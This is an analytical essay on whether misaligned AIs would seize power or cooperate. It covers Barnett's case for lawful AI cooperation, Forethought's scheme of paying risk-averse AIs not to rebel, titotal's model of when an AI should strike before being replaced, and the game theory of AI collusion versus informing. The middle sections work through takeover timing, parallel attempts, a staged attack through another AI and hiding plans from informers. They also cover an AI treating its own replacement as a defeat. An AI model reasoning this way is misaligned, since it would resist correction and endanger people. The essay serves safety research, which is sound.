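Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks an AI could gain a great deal from lawful cooperation. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy what it wants. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could buy an enormous number. To take over by force, it would have to fight humans and every AI that stood to lose, and someone might expose the plan before it was ready. Barnett also points out that people live among others who don't fully share their values, and hardly any try to seize the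 world.

He doesn't think AIs would have much reason to rob people who had become weak, any more than a billionaire has reason to rob a shop assistant. An AI that owned property would want the law to protect owners, because newer AIs would one day surpass it too. Similarly, countries with good institutions don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would then wonder whether they were next.

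One of Barnett's critics brings up the Neanderthals. Early humans had no common leader and often fought each other, and fighting the Neanderthals must have harmed them too. The Neanderthals still died out, probably in large part because of humans. Barnett accepts that a less capable group sometimes disappears in this way, but denies that this is what normally happens.

Others object that an AI could obey the law only until it could safely break it. Its honest earnings would then be preparation for a takeover, or a fallback if the takeover failed, rather than an alternative to it. AIs might also respect each other's property and divide up everyone else's. Barnett doubts that they would form a single bloc against humans, and expects any war to have humans and AIs on both sides. But human labour might by then be worth so little that neither side had much reason to protect it. Barnett replies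 that people could live on investments and pensions, as many old people do now.

Lawful work might also pay an AI badly, because anyone could train a competitor to do the same job. And the law doesn't let an AI own what it earns, so it can't yet build the lawful fortune that Barnett describes. Property rights would give AIs something to lose, but also money they could spend on a takeover.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

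People could instead offer a misaligned AI a deal. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that rebellions are rare in rich democracies largely because people there live well and have a lot to lose. An AI with a decent, secure income might be reluctant to rebel for the same reason.

Some AIs might value every extra dollar equally, which would make them hard to bargain with. If such an AI had a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars (MacAskill's rough figure), people would have to offer it more than $500 trillion not to try. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed sum to a gamble on an enormous one.

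Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group where MacAskill works, proposes a particular kind of risk aversion. An AI with wealth of w dollars would have a utility, a measure of how much it values that wealth, of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and it never goes above 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to this AI than $394. In the paper's example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. An offer of $394, or about ten cents a day if spread out as a wage, is then enough to make it cooperate.

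The table uses the same formula to calculate the price for each chance of success given earlier. It assumes 51% trust in the offer and a world worth a quadrillion dollars.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Offer needed if every dollar counts equally | Offer needed if the AI is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | $471 trillion | $64 |
| 34% | $667 trillion | $110 |
| 50% | $980 trillion | $394 |
| 52% | More than the world is worth | No offer is enough |

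If hedging raised a risk-averse AI's chance of taking over from 24% to 34%, the payment needed to win its cooperation would rise by $46. But if hedging made takeover more likely than getting paid, no sum would be enough. Trust therefore matters much more here than generosity, and an AI has reasons for distrust. It can't sue anyone who cheats it, and MacAskill notes that people control almost everything it sees, so an offer might be part of a test. An apparent chance to take over might also be a test, which would make rebellion look less promising. Forethought recommends that developers actually pay their AIs, build a record of keeping promises, and offer many times the minimum in case they have misjudged an AI's preferences.

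An AI can also be too risk-averse. It might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394, so it would not rebel but would steal small amounts. There is more room for error on the side of too little risk aversion. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example would still accept $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, and a day's work by a superintelligence would be worth far more than that.

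Some cautious people would refuse one coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, but accept a hundred tosses because they would almost certainly come out ahead. An AI with Forethought's preferences would refuse the hundred as well. But this protection works only when the gains and losses from separate gambles are added together. If a single success would give the AI control of the world, each extra attempt could still raise its chance of success, possibly above its confidence that it would receive the payment.

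It isn't clear that developers can reliably train such preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave like it. On a test of risk aversion, these models did about as well as models trained directly on the test's format. On unfamiliar kinds of problems, two of the four did better than the directly trained ones. These results are encouraging, but nobody can safely test whether a model would still be cautious if it had a real chance to take over.

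Critics also worry that a risk-averse AI would be useless for running a large company, which has to take risks. Forethought answers that hedge funds already use bonuses to make cautious traders take risks with the fund's money. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse AIs would never make the early, clumsy attempts at rebellion that could warn people, and would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that people could pay an AI for evidence that it or another AI was misaligned, and so get the warning without the damage. But people might take a confession less seriously than an actual attempt, especially if they had paid for the confession.

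### Acting before it is replaced

An AI that expects to become stronger has a reason to wait, but so do its rivals. In a simple model by the blogger titotal, an AI's overall chance of gaining control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of similar AIs that would then compete for control.

As an invented example, suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half each year. The AI should wait between six and seven years, until it is certain to beat humanity. By then there are about 15 AIs, so its overall chance of being the one that wins is about 7%. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls from the first day, so it should attack at once, even if its initial chance is one in a million rather than 1%. Surprisingly, an AI may act sooner because it is weak and improving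 slowly.

An AI's successor can be one of these rivals. If a developer changes the model's goals in the next version, the old version may see its replacement as a defeat. In the example with values from 0 to 1, cooperation might then be worth only 0.05 to the old version, and a takeover attempt with a 24% chance of success would be well worth making. The old version would also have no time to retry after a failure, so it would have more reason to run several efforts at once.

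An AI facing a less urgent threat could have reason to wait. Suppose it has a 24% chance of success now, gets nothing from cooperating, and has a 20% chance of being replaced within a year. Waiting a year is better if it expects its chance of success to be above 30% by then, because it has an 80% chance of not being replaced, and 80% of 30% is 24%.

titotal expects an AI under this pressure to prefer quick plans, even risky ones. It might also stage a moderately destructive attack through another AI, so that frightened people would build fewer rivals. If many AIs acted this early, people would see a stream of failed attacks, and a slow takeover behind a peaceful façade would be unlikely.

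But the model assumes that AIs want completely incompatible things and that a replaced AI gets nothing. A successor that kept most of the AI's goals would be much less of a threat to it. Developers could also promise an AI a payment that it would still receive after being replaced. If the AI believed them, it would have less reason to act early.

### Would rival AIs be partners or informers?

Two AIs could improve their chances of ending up in control by preparing together, but titotal thinks each would be tempted to strike first. The table gives titotal's illustrative percentage chances for each AI, with A's first.

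| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

A and B each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 20% when they could have had 50%. But A gains only one percentage point by betraying a partner that waits, so even a small penalty for betrayal, such as losing the help of a third AI, might keep the partnership together.

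AIs with different goals could also agree to share the world, or to pursue a compromise between their goals. They would have to trust each other to keep the agreement afterwards. Some people think AIs could establish this trust better than humans by proving to each other what they want. That would require an AI to read goals in a model's weights, which the model's developers can't yet do reliably.

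An AI looking for partners also risks approaching one that will report it. Suppose A invites B to join an attempt with a 50% chance of success and offers half the world, which B values at 0.5. Joining is worth 0.25 to B, so B should report A to its developer if doing so would get it 0.3. A could offer B 70% of the world, but A's own share would then be worth only 0.15, less than the 0.3 it could get by cooperating with people. No division satisfies both unless the attempt has at least a 60% chance of success. With four such AIs, even certain success would not be enough, because they could get a total of 1.2 by cooperating with people, while the whole world is worth only 1.

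Risk-averse AIs would accept much smaller shares, so a rival could also win them over with a small offer. But Forethought thinks they would usually trust the developer more. An AI that thinks the developer is 51% likely to pay a promised $394, and a stranger 50% likely to keep his promise, will turn down the stranger even if he offers the universe. MacAskill also proposes paying AIs for evidence against other AIs, which would give any AI with a plan another reason to keep it secret.

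Copies that share a goal don't have this problem, because it doesn't matter to them which copy ends up in control. Carlsmith notes that an AI from another company is more likely to stay loyal if that company trained it differently. A developer that wants an AI to monitor its model may therefore do better with another company's model than with a second copy of its own.
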